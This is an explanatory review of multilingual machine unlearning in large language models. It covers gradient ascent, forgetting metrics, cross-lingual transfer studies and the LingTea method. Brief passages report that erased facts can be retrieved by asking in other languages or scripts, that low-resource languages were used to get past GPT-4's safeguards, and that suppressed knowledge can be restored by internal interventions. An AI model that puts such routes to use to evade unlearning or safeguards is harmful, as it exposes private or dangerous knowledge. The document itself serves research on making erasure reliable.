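# Adaptive multilingual unlearning: when knowledge erased in one language survives in others

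## What unlearning is, and why language matters to it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. For a large language model, that data might be a person's home address, a chapter of a novel or advice on handling a pathogen. What the model has learned is spread over millions or billions of numerical parameters, so a developer has to adjust those parameters and cannot delete an item like a row in a database. Most research has dealt with one language at a time, usually English. A multilingual model may be able to give the same fact in dozens of languages, which makes it harder to remove the fact and to check that it is gone.

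### Reasons for removing knowledge

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. Language models memorize parts of their training text and can repeat them. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites the chatbot Iruda, which became the subject of a lawsuit in 2021 after it generated real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right to have an organization erase their personal data without undue delay. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions to this right, which include freedom of expression and scientific research.

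It is less clear how far this right extends to a trained model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considers in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so the GDPR can apply to the model as well as the dataset. If a developer used the data unlawfully, a regulator may order the erasure of part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, of the whole dataset or even the model. Regulators may also consider technical and financial feasibility. The French regulator, CNIL, similarly says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* that erasure from the model itself presents "unprecedented difficulties" and that disproportionate cost can count against a request. Where retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL asks for filters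 on the model's output (PPC Land, *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*), although these leave the knowledge in the model.

Copyright and safety are also reasons for unlearning. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) mentions models that could reproduce text from the Harry Potter novels, and assistants for biologists that could inadvertently help someone develop a biological weapon. A developer can specify the text of a novel more easily than dangerous biological knowledge, which has no clear boundary and much of which is closely related to ordinary biology that the model should keep.

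### The ideal: training again without the data

In principle, the developer can simply divide the training data into a *forget set*, the examples to be removed, and a *retain set*, everything else, and train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This *retrained reference model* was never trained on the forget set, so its behavior is by definition what unlearning should produce.

Retraining a large model for every erasure request is impractical, because training takes a great deal of computation and requests can arrive at any time. Jang and colleagues estimated that unlearning a set of passages from a model with 2.7 billion parameters took about 3.5 million times less computation than retraining it. Practical methods therefore start from the existing model and train it a little further to try to approximate the retrained one.

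### Gradient ascent

A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its tokens. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to make the texts in the training set more probable.

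Jang and colleagues proposed running this in reverse on the texts to be forgotten. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the quantity to be minimized is

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $x_t$ after all the tokens before it. This is the form that Choi, Min and Choo (2024) use in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. The usual training loss is the same expression with a minus sign in front. Pushing $\mathcal{L}_f$ down therefore pushes the usual loss up, hence the name *gradient ascent*.

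Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to the three-token text "Lena moved north": 0.1 for "Lena" as the opening word, 0.5 for "moved" after "Lena", and 0.8 for "north" after "Lena moved". The whole text then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, and $\mathcal{L}_f$, the average of the three natural logarithms, is about −1.07. After some steps of gradient ascent, the three probabilities might be 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1. $\mathcal{L}_f$ would then be about −2.30, and the text's probability would be 0.001, a fortieth of what it was.

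The formula has no stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The push also gets stronger as the unwanted token becomes less likely. A model computes a score for each candidate token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the unwanted token has probability $p$, the push on its score is proportional to $1-p$, so it rises from 20% of full strength when $p$ is 0.8 to 99% when $p$ is 0.01. In ordinary training, the same factor makes the push fade as the right token approaches certainty. Because the model uses the same parameters for all other text, continued pushing also damages them for unrelated purposes.

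Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn 5% of the authors in TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. The model's resemblance to one retrained without those authors improved briefly, then declined. Its general performance quickly dropped to zero, and its answers turned into gibberish. They call this *catastrophic collapse*. Their own method, negative preference optimization, makes smaller updates on texts that have already become improbable.

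Jang and colleagues had reported much milder damage, but the two findings are compatible, because Jang's team stopped as soon as the passages met a threshold for being forgotten and, in their main tests, removed only 32 passages at a time. Their largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, fell only from 52.3% to 51.9% in average accuracy on nine benchmarks. The smallest, with 125 million, fell from 43.4% to 39.9% and lost most of its score on dialogue tasks. Removing 128 passages at once substantially harmed models of every size. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) similarly concludes that gradient ascent often works on small datasets over a few passes, but that prolonged use can leave a model practically unusable. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared nine unlearning methods and found that those based on gradient ascent still severely reduced the number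 of general-knowledge questions a model could answer, and tended to make it produce strings of repeated symbols.

For this reason, most methods train on the retain set at the same time. One part of the loss makes the forget texts less probable, another preserves the rest of the model's behavior, and a weight balances the two. The second part can be the ordinary training loss on retain texts or a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities. LingTea, the method of Choi and colleagues, mixes this retain loss and penalty in proportions that depend on the text. The retain set is usually a small sample of what the model should keep. Choi and colleagues used between 32 and 128 retain examples alongside 32 forget examples, and so few retain examples can cover only a fraction of what a model knows.

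### Measuring what is left

Three measures recur in this work.

*Memorization accuracy* is the share of tokens in a text for which the model's top prediction, given the preceding tokens, is correct. If the top prediction is correct for 12 of 20 tokens, memorization accuracy is 60%.

*Probing accuracy* is the share of fill-in-the-blank facts for which the model ranks the right answer first. For example, the model gets "Paris is the capital of ___" right if it ranks "France" first. If it gets 8 of 32 facts right, its probing accuracy is 25%.

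*Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text, with higher values meaning worse prediction. It is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, reversing the sign and taking the exponential. "Lena moved north" had a perplexity of about 2.9 before unlearning and 10 after it, as if the model had gone from choosing among about three equally likely tokens at each step to choosing among ten.

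After unlearning, a model should score about as well on the forget set as it does on text it has never seen. That score is above zero, because grammar and common phrases make many tokens predictable. On 10,000 passages outside the training data, the three models tested by Jang and colleagues had average memorization accuracies between about 30% and 34%. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model's accuracy on it was no higher than this average and it passed a second test, of how much of the passage the model would reproduce when given its beginning. On the passages to be removed, the largest model's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 31.0%, which is about the level for unseen text. Choi and colleagues note that 0% is attainable, but only with significant damage to the model's other abilities.

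The same holds for multiple-choice tests. Gu and colleagues aim for 25% accuracy, the rate of random guessing, on four-option questions about hazardous biology. A model that scored 0% would be avoiding the right answer every time, so a user could find it by eliminating the options the model chose.

Even a score that matches the retrained reference model's is weak evidence on its own. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) compared several unlearning methods on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, at the point where their loss on the forget set equaled that of a retrained network. The unlearned networks' answers still differed widely from one another and from the retrained network's. A stronger test compares outputs on as many kinds of input as possible, including questions in other languages if the model is multilingual.

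### One fact, many languages

A multilingual model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's *representation* (a long list of numbers) into a new one. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work that found a rough division of labor among the layers. The first layers take in the words of a particular language. The middle layers work in a space of concepts that the languages largely share, which is often aligned with the dominant language of the training data. The last layers turn the result back into words of the required language. On this account, a model doesn't keep a separate store of knowledge for each language. It holds a fact partly in shared representations and partly in language-specific ones that connect the fact to Turkish or Chinese wording.

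The sharing of knowledge between languages is far from complete. Before any unlearning, Xiang and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on English text about TOFU's invented authors, then asked it about some of them in five languages. On a scale where 100 means that every answer agrees in meaning with the truth, the model scored 93 in English, 15 in Russian, 14 in Chinese, 11 in German and 10 in Turkish. Plain questions in the other languages failed to retrieve most of what it had learned in English. The gap is milder for established facts. Choi and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, on about a thousand facts translated into each language. The unmodified model ranked the right answer first for 46.6% of them in English, 26.4% in French and 10.8% in Bengali.

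Unequal training data are a likely part of the reason. Researchers call a language *high-resource* or *low-resource* according to how much of its text a model has trained on. Choi and colleagues list the amounts for BLOOM and for XGLM, another open multilingual model. A selection, in gigabytes of text:

| Language | XGLM | BLOOM |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 3,324.45 | 484.95 |
| Chinese | 485.32 | 261.02 |
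| French | 303.76 | 208.24 |
| Vietnamese | 50.45 | 43.71 |
| Hindi | 26.63 | 24.62 |
| Urdu | 7.77 | 2.78 |
| Swahili | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| Basque | 0.35 | 2.36 |

XGLM's training data had about 9,500 times as much English as Basque. BLOOM's data were more even, but still had about 2,000 times as much English as Swahili. The resource labels are also coarse. Vietnamese counts as high-resource in this grouping, although XGLM had less than a sixtieth as much Vietnamese as English. How languages rank also depends on the model. Swahili had nine times as much text as Basque in XGLM, but about a tenth as much in BLOOM.

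Suppose a developer applies gradient ascent to the English wording of a fact. This might change the representation that languages share and so weaken the fact in all of them. Or it might change only the steps that produce the English words, so that the model still gives the answer when asked in Basque or Swahili. Choi and colleagues found that forgetting often fails to carry over to other languages. A person who has asked for erasure, or a developer trying to withhold dangerous knowledge, needs to know whether removing a fact in one language removes it in the others.

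## What happens when a fact is unlearned in only one language

Choi and colleagues first applied unlearning to BLOOM with English data only, then measured memorization accuracy in a range of languages. Accuracy hardly fell in the languages other than English. They published this result as a plot, without exact values, and concluded that existing unlearning methods do not carry over from one language to another. They also warned that people could exploit this gap by asking in a low-resource language, since researchers had already used such languages to get past GPT-4's safeguards.

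That conclusion is broad for a preliminary test on one model. Later studies with newer models and more controlled designs found that forgetting often does reach other languages, though unevenly.

### False news and invented authors

Lu and Koehn (2025), in *Learn and Unlearn*, found that when a model learned a false story in one language during training, whichever language it was, the story could spread to its answers in others. Unlearning with English data alone did not stop this and could reinforce the false content in other languages. Only unlearning in both English and the story's original language removed it everywhere. This is fairly encouraging, since two languages were enough. However, each training run used false news in a single language. In practice, false news often circulates in several languages at once, and a developer may not know which was the original.

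To control for this, most later studies use TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because these authors do not exist, a model has no information about them until a researcher trains it on the answers, so the researcher knows exactly which facts the model has learned and in which language. The researcher then chooses some authors as the forget set. Making a retrained reference model also takes little compute, because the researcher only has to train a fresh copy of the model on the remaining authors.

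In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into ten languages and trained Aya-Expanse 8B, an open multilingual model, on all ten versions. They then made the model unlearn two of TOFU's invented authors in one language at a time and measured how probable the correct answers remained in each of the others. One of the invented authors was a Kuwaiti who had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. After unlearning in English, the model answered the English question with a made-up award but still named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. After unlearning in French, it failed in both languages.

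Farashah and colleagues conclude that forgetting stays mostly within the language of unlearning, but some of their language pairs are exceptions. After unlearning in English, the probability of the correct answers in Russian dropped to 38% of its earlier level. After unlearning in Russian, the probability in English dropped to 20%. Unlearning in Farsi reduced the probability in Arabic to 31%, while unlearning in Arabic barely affected Farsi.

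The three unlearning methods produced similar patterns of transfer between languages. Grammatical similarity predicted transfer better than similarity in sound, but its correlation with transfer was only 0.35 to 0.40, so it accounted for just 12–16% of the variation between language pairs. A developer could not use it to predict reliably in which languages a model will still reveal the erased fact.

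The same team also tried to unlearn stereotypes about nationalities, and doing so in English reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages. This is weaker evidence that forgetting transfers, because the training also rewarded the model for choosing "Unknown". The team had to add a penalty to stop the model from giving neutral answers to unrelated questions too. The effect in other languages may have come partly from a tendency to decline to answer.

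### Five languages, taught one at a time

When a model has learned a fact in ten languages, it is hard to tell whether a leak comes from shared knowledge or from a separate copy. Xiang and colleagues therefore taught Qwen2.5-7B about the TOFU authors in one language only, had it unlearn two of them in the same language or another one, and then asked it about those two. For the unlearning step, they trained the model to prefer an answer such as "I don't know" to the true one. They repeated each experiment with five different choices of authors.

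The experiments used English, German, Russian, Turkish and Chinese to separate the effect of script from that of language family. German shares both with English. Turkish shares only the Latin script, Russian shares only the Indo-European family, and Chinese shares neither.

The table gives their results for questions in the language the model had learned the facts in. Scores again measure agreement with the truth, from 0 to 100.

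| Facts taught in | Score before | Change after unlearning in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning facts in the language they were taught in removed nearly all of the knowledge, but unlearning them in a different language removed at most a little over half, and none for facts taught in Chinese. The effect also depends on direction. Unlearning in English lowered scores on facts taught in Turkish by 55 points, while unlearning in Turkish lowered scores on facts taught in English by 16 points, with a margin of error of 13 points.

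Script seems to matter a good deal. Unlearning in English had a large effect on facts taught in German and Turkish, which also use Latin script, a small effect on those taught in Russian, and none on those taught in Chinese. The difference between Russian and Chinese is consistent with an influence of language family. Xiang and colleagues consider transfer strongest where languages share both script and family, as English and German do, but this is at best a tendency, because unlearning in English affected facts taught in Turkish more than those taught in German.

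They also suggest that unlearning transfers best from languages with a lot of training text, such as English and Chinese. English fits this well, but in the table Chinese does not, since unlearning in Chinese had less effect than unlearning in German on facts taught in English, Russian or Turkish. The general pattern held for a second model, Gemma2-9B, and for two other unlearning methods.

The model that had learned its facts in Turkish scored only 11 on English questions about them, yet unlearning in English removed more than half of the knowledge it could express in Turkish. This looks odd at first because the model could hardly express that knowledge in English.

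In a further experiment, the researchers gave German questions to the model that had learned its facts in English. It scored 61 points higher when told to reply in English than when it replied in German. The model could apparently retrieve the facts from German questions but had difficulty putting the answers into German. This suggests that unlearning in a weak language can disturb knowledge that the model uses in a strong one. Across language pairs, unlearning tended to transfer more when the model gained more from replying in the language in which it had learned the facts (a correlation of 0.50).

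### The same language in two scripts

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tested the effect of script more directly. They translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. They removed 20 of TOFU's 200 authors, which is harder than removing two.

Their measure is TOFU's own forgetting test. As Lizzo and Heck (2026) describe it in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, a later paper on the same experiments, the test compares the unlearned model's behavior with that of the retrained reference model. It produces a p-value, and a low one means that the two models clearly differ. The pass mark is 0.1. Before unlearning, the p-values for Llama 3 were below one in a hundred billion in every language. Afterwards they were as follows:

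| Tested in | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Hindi script | Unlearned in romanized Hindi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 0.257 | 0.002 | 0.112 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.00004 | 0.072 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.0000009 | 0.052 |
| Romanized Hindi | 0.174 | 0.090 | 0.187 |
| Hindi script | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.153 |

After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passes the test in Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi but fails in Hindi script. The wording is the same in both versions of Hindi, so the script alone can determine whether the model passes. A developer who checked only languages in Latin script would have concluded that the unlearning worked. The failure is easy to overstate, though, because the p-value of 0.04 is much closer to the pass mark than to the model's starting value, and passing means only that the test found no clear difference.

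The problem persisted in newer models. With Llama 4, after unlearning in English, the p-value in Hindi script rose to 0.085 but was still a fail, while the p-value in romanized Hindi dropped from 0.174, a pass, to 0.095, a fail.

These results also depend heavily on the method. Lizzo and Heck used their own method, UNLEARN, which looks for the part of the model's parameters associated with the target facts, separates it from related knowledge and subtracts it. The six other methods they tried, including gradient ascent, failed the test even when both unlearning and testing were in English. The best of the six, FLAT, came close in English on Llama 3, with a p-value of 0.084, but its p-value in Spanish was about two in a trillion. So the agreement Farashah's team found between methods may hold only for those that train the model further, as all three of theirs did.

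Lizzo and Heck found that unlearning in several languages together helped. They unlearned in every language but one and tested the model in the held-out language. Llama 4 passed in Hindi script this way, with a score of 0.123, which it had not done after unlearning in any other single language. However, the unlearned languages appear to have included romanized Hindi, so Hindi was not entirely held out. They say the improvement held for every held-out language, but their figures include exceptions. Aya 23, another multilingual model, scored lower in Spanish after joint unlearning (0.165) than after unlearning in English alone (0.248).

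The researchers then used UNLEARN to split what it had found into a component shared by all the languages and a smaller remainder for each. Removing the shared component made the model pass the forgetting test in every language. Removing the remainder for one language caused forgetting in that language and little or none elsewhere. This supports the account that knowledge is partly shared and partly language-specific, and suggests that how far forgetting spreads depends on which part a method changes.

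### Leaks that averages hide

Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, used real facts instead of invented ones. Their benchmark, CLLPU, draws on events after the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the model was unlikely to know them already. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 500 facts to be forgotten and 500 similar facts to be kept, all in ten languages. A fact about Hurricane Helene, for example, might have a counterpart about Hurricane Milton. They then applied six unlearning methods in one language at a time. They measured how accessible a fact remained by scoring the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

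The differences between directions were even larger here. With a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set, unlearning in Bengali left an accessibility of 0.519 in English, while unlearning in English left 0.009 in Bengali. The average before unlearning was 0.766, so someone who asked in English could still retrieve much of what the developer had removed in Bengali.

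Shao and colleagues describe forgetting across languages as incomplete, because scores in other languages were higher than in the language of unlearning. But the retrained reference model, which had never seen the facts, scored 0.21, while the averages in other languages after unlearning were between 0.04 and 0.16, depending on the method. On average, then, all six methods lowered scores too far. The leaks, including the score of 0.519, appear only in particular pairs of languages, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss them.

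Unlearning also damaged the model's knowledge of facts it was meant to keep. With the method that preserved these facts best, their score was 0.78 in the language of unlearning, slightly above the original 0.76, but fell to 0.43 in the other languages. The researchers had trained on retain examples only in the language of unlearning, which did little to protect the facts in other languages. This is a reason to include several languages in the retain set as well as the forget set.

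General tests can miss this kind of damage. In a second set of experiments, the model was supposed to forget facts in one language and keep them in the others. Gradient ascent lowered its accuracy on Belebele, a multilingual reading test, only from 81% to 79%. But in the language used for unlearning, its score on similar facts that it should have kept fell from 0.83 to 0.08. None of the six methods confined the forgetting to one language. In the other languages, the score on the target facts fell from 0.81 to 0.18 at most.

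Farashah's team got a very different result. They also taught their model in ten languages, but found that forgetting mostly stayed in the language where they had applied it. Scale may explain the difference, since they removed 40 answers and Shao's team removed 500. But the two studies also used different models, facts and scores, so comparing them can't confirm this.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

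A model that no longer gives an answer may have lost the knowledge (*erasure*), or it may still have the knowledge but fail to express it (*suppression*). The difference matters for privacy because someone may find a way to undo suppression.

Xiang and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the same questions before and after unlearning. The relationship between languages was almost unchanged in the early and middle layers, and the main differences appeared in the late layers, which turn concepts into words. A second analysis found some changes in earlier layers, but the representations did not return to what they had been before the model learned about the authors. Both findings suggest that unlearning suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it.

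The researchers then restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma by intervening in each model's internal processing while it answered, without retraining it or using the forgotten answers. An intervention derived from English questions alone also restored some of the knowledge in the other four languages, so unlearning seems to have added a similar block in all five languages. Random interventions of the same strength restored much less.

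These figures are upper limits, because the researchers tuned the strength of the intervention for the greatest recovery. The approach also requires access to the model's internals, which anyone who downloads an open model has but users of a commercial chatbot do not. Training a model to say "I don't know" perhaps unsurprisingly leaves the knowledge in place, but the researchers saw the same patterns with gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, which do not teach a refusal.

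Removing the shared component, as Lizzo and Heck did, may come closer to erasure. Their experiments do not establish this, since they tested whether the model still behaved as if it knew the facts and did not try to recover the facts. Lizzo and Heck argue that passing such a test is not enough for privacy, and they name deliberate recovery attempts as a priority for future benchmarks.

### How far the claim holds

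Choi and colleagues' claim that unlearning in one language "does not necessarily transfer to others" is well supported. Each of the later studies found at least one combination of languages in which the knowledge survived. Choi and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that existing methods do not transfer at all, which is wrong as a general statement. Transfer is partial, can be strong in one direction and weak in the other, and varies with the model and the method.

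The result may also depend on how the model learned the fact. The later studies mostly taught their models new facts through brief extra training, whereas Choi and colleagues used BLOOM without this extra training. Xiang and colleagues caution that knowledge from a model's original training may respond differently to unlearning. Most erasure requests would concern that kind of knowledge, but there is less evidence about it.

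Developers have no simple rule for predicting which languages a fact will survive in. English is often the best single language to unlearn in, but unlearning in English had no effect on facts that Qwen had learned in Chinese. The obvious alternative is to unlearn in many languages at once while protecting other knowledge in all of them, including those the model handles badly.

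## How LingTea works

LingTea trains a model to unlearn in many languages in a single run. It protects other knowledge differently depending on how well the original model predicts each text. Choi and colleagues use two copies of the original model, a *teacher* whose parameters stay frozen and a *student* that they train.

### The training loop

The method needs parallel data, meaning the same sentences or facts written in every language. For ten languages, a developer needs ten versions each of the forget set and the retain set. Unlearning succeeds if, in all ten languages, the student loses the forget texts and keeps the retain texts.

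Going through all ten languages in turn would take about ten times as long as unlearning in one. LingTea instead picks a language at random each time it uses a text, an idea from earlier work on editing facts in multilingual models. The same sentence might appear in Swahili on one pass through the data and in French on the next. Choi and colleagues report that this takes no longer than unlearning in a single language. But if the ten languages are equally likely, a sentence's version in any given language still has a 35% chance of being unused after ten passes and a 12% chance after twenty.

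Training alternates between two kinds of update. The first is gradient ascent on forget texts, which lowers the forgetting loss $\mathcal{L}_f$. Choi and colleagues process the whole forget set at once, so that the student forgets all the texts together. The second kind of update lowers a retain loss, $\mathcal{L}_r$, on texts the student should keep. The overall objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_f + \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_r,$$

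where $\lambda$ sets how much retention counts relative to forgetting. The researchers tried values between 0.1 and 10 and settled on 1.0 for all four of their models. They alternate the updates because the two losses work against each other and training is more stable this way.

In the version that Choi and colleagues posted in June 2024, the forgetting loss and the ordinary training loss have the wrong signs. Minimizing them as written there would teach the student the forget texts and erase its knowledge of the retain texts, so implementations should use the formulas in the published version.

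### Copying the teacher or learning from the text

The adaptive part of LingTea is its retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \kappa \cdot \mathcal{L}_{LT} + (1-\kappa) \cdot \mathcal{L}_{LM}.$$

The "language teaching" loss, $\mathcal{L}_{LT}$, measures how far the student's predictions have moved from the teacher's. $\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain text. The weight $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, balances the two.

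The teaching loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. At each position in the text, it compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)}.$$

The result is zero if the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose only three words could come next, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the student gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the divergence is about 0.13. The divergence is especially large when the student gives almost no probability to a word to which the teacher gives a high probability. $\mathcal{L}_{LT}$ is the average divergence over all positions in the text.

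If the teacher predicts French well, its probabilities contain more information than the text itself because they show which other words would have fitted and how well. Copying them preserves that knowledge. Ordinary training treats one word as right and all others as wrong, so it provides less information per text, which matters more with only about a hundred retain texts. But if the teacher predicts Basque poorly, copying its probabilities would preserve its mistakes, and the student can learn more from the Basque text.

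This goes further than unlearning requires. A retrained reference model would be about as bad at Basque as the original, so a method that only removed the forget set would not fix that weakness. LingTea can improve the model as it unlearns. In the smaller XGLM model, it lowered average perplexity on test sentences in low-resource languages from 153.9 to 127.8.

The weight $\kappa$ is the teacher's confidence, the average probability that it gives to the tokens of the retain text:

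$$\kappa = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{\theta_0}(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the teacher's parameters. The paper prints a dot in place of $x_t$, which would normally mean the probabilities of all possible tokens. Since $\kappa$ has to be a single number, the probability of the actual token is the natural reading.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the retain set includes a French text and a Basque text, each three tokens long.

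| | French text | Basque text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Teacher's probabilities for the three tokens | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.06 |
| Teacher confidence $\kappa$ | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Teaching loss $\mathcal{L}_{LT}$ at the first step | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ at the first step | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ at the first step | 0.21 | 1.97 |

At the first step, student and teacher are identical, so the teaching loss is zero. The French retain loss is therefore 0.40 × 0.52 ≈ 0.21, and the Basque one is 0.88 × 2.24 ≈ 1.97. The Basque loss would be larger even without $\kappa$, because the model predicts the Basque text badly, but $\kappa$ raises the ratio of Basque to French loss from about four to more than nine.

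Minimizing $\mathcal{L}_r$ is equivalent to training the student toward a target that blends the teacher's probabilities, with weight $\kappa$, and a probability of 1 for the actual next token, with weight $1-\kappa$. For the first French token, the target probability is 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.40 = 0.76, compared with the teacher's 0.6. For the first Basque token, it is 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.88 ≈ 0.89, compared with the teacher's 0.1.

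So the retain loss pulls the student away from the teacher even in French, and much further in Basque. With so few retain texts, the student might memorize the Basque ones without getting better at Basque. To guard against this, Choi and colleagues choose their settings by perplexity on separate validation texts.

### What the weight applies to

LingTea calculates $\kappa$ separately for each text. The formula contains no weight for French or Basque as such, although the abstract's phrase "language-dependent weights" encourages the common summary of LingTea as a method that weights each language. Texts in high-resource languages will tend to have a higher $\kappa$ because the teacher predicts them better, but a French text full of rare names could have a lower $\kappa$ than a Basque text made up of common phrases.

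The weight affects only what the student retains. The forgetting loss is the same for every language, and so is $\lambda$. If a fact is harder to remove in one language, LingTea does not strengthen the forgetting loss there. Choi and colleagues suggest that sampling some languages more often could help, but they did not test it.

Choi, Min and Choo (2024) also discuss the objection that a developer could instead train the model on more text in its weak languages. They reply that the model might still struggle with rare tokens in any language, and that LingTea's strength is "fine-grained control over individual tokens". The published formula does not provide this control, because it averages over the text and gives every token the same weight. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, and the teacher gives 19 of them a probability of 0.6 and one rare name a probability of 0.01. The average is 0.57, so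 the student copies the teacher's prediction for the name with a weight of 0.57, even though that prediction is poor. A separate weight $\kappa$ for each token would fix this. The released code includes scripts for both main experiments, so developers who want to reproduce the results can compare its calculation of $\kappa$ with the formula.

LingTea changes the parameters that the model already has. It has no separate component for any language, and it adds no adapters, which are small modules that a developer adds to a model and trains for a particular purpose. In a later paper, Lizzo and Heck mistakenly write that Choi and colleagues "introduce language specific adapters".

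### Whether the weight matters

Choi and colleagues also test two simpler methods that correspond to the extremes of $\kappa$. Both use gradient ascent on the forget texts. To protect other knowledge, *GradAscent+* uses ordinary training on retain texts ($\kappa = 0$), while *GA+KL* only copies the teacher ($\kappa = 1$). If adapting the weight is useful, LingTea should do better than both.

The table gives their results for the 3-billion-parameter BLOOM model. Each cell shows memorization accuracy on the forget set, where lower is better, followed by perplexity on separate test sentences, which should stay close to its original value.

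| Method | English | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 35.8% / 42.7 | 35.1% / 45.4 | 27.2% / 154.9 |
| GradAscent+ ($\kappa = 0$) | 25.5% / 54.5 | 24.1% / 65.9 | 15.0% / 311.8 |
| GA+KL ($\kappa = 1$) | 21.3% / 334.8 | 21.5% / 206.9 | 17.5% / 785.1 |
| LingTea | 17.8% / 51.0 | 21.0% / 60.0 | 17.0% / 233.0 |

In English, LingTea forgets the most and does the least damage. In the other languages, it forgets only slightly more than GA+KL but does much less damage. In low-resource languages, GradAscent+ forgets more than LingTea but also raises perplexity more.

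These comparisons do not isolate the effect of $\kappa$, because the researchers tuned each method separately. They looked for settings that removed as much as possible while keeping perplexity close to the original, but the methods balanced these two goals very differently. On the smaller BLOOM model, GradAscent+ removed little and left English test perplexity almost unchanged, at 72.4 compared with 73.2 originally. LingTea removed much more but raised perplexity to 86.7. A more aggressive GradAscent+ run might have come closer to LingTea's result. GA+KL missed the tuning target, raising perplexity on the same model to 26,367, about 360 times the original, so it may be a weak baseline.

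Choi and colleagues tested the adaptive $\kappa$ more directly by replacing it with a constant and keeping the rest of LingTea's procedure. They used the larger BLOOM model and tried values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The adaptive version had the lowest memorization accuracy on the forget set in English, high-resource languages and low-resource languages, and its accuracy on test sentences was competitive.

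This is the best evidence for the adaptive weight, but it comes from one model, and the researchers give the results only as a chart. They also measured retention only by memorization accuracy, which can miss serious damage because it doesn't reflect how improbable the right token has become when the model's top prediction is wrong. In the earlier comparison, GA+KL and LingTea both had 35.5% accuracy on English test sentences, although GA+KL's perplexity was more than six times as high.

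The constants of 0.1 and 0.3 are probably the most informative to compare with LingTea. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, the average probability it gives to the actual next token cannot exceed the share of tokens it predicts correctly. The original BLOOM model predicted 36.6% of tokens correctly in English test sentences and 27.0% in low-resource languages. Its average $\kappa$ on similar retain texts is therefore likely to be below about 0.37 in English and 0.27 in low-resource languages, well under the 0.60 in the invented French example. LingTea would then rely mostly on ordinary training and give moderate weight to matching the teacher. If it beats constants in that range, the benefit should come from varying the weight between texts, unless the runs differed in other ways. Shuffling the $\kappa$ values among the texts would test this, because it would keep the average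 weight but break the link between each text's weight and the teacher's confidence.

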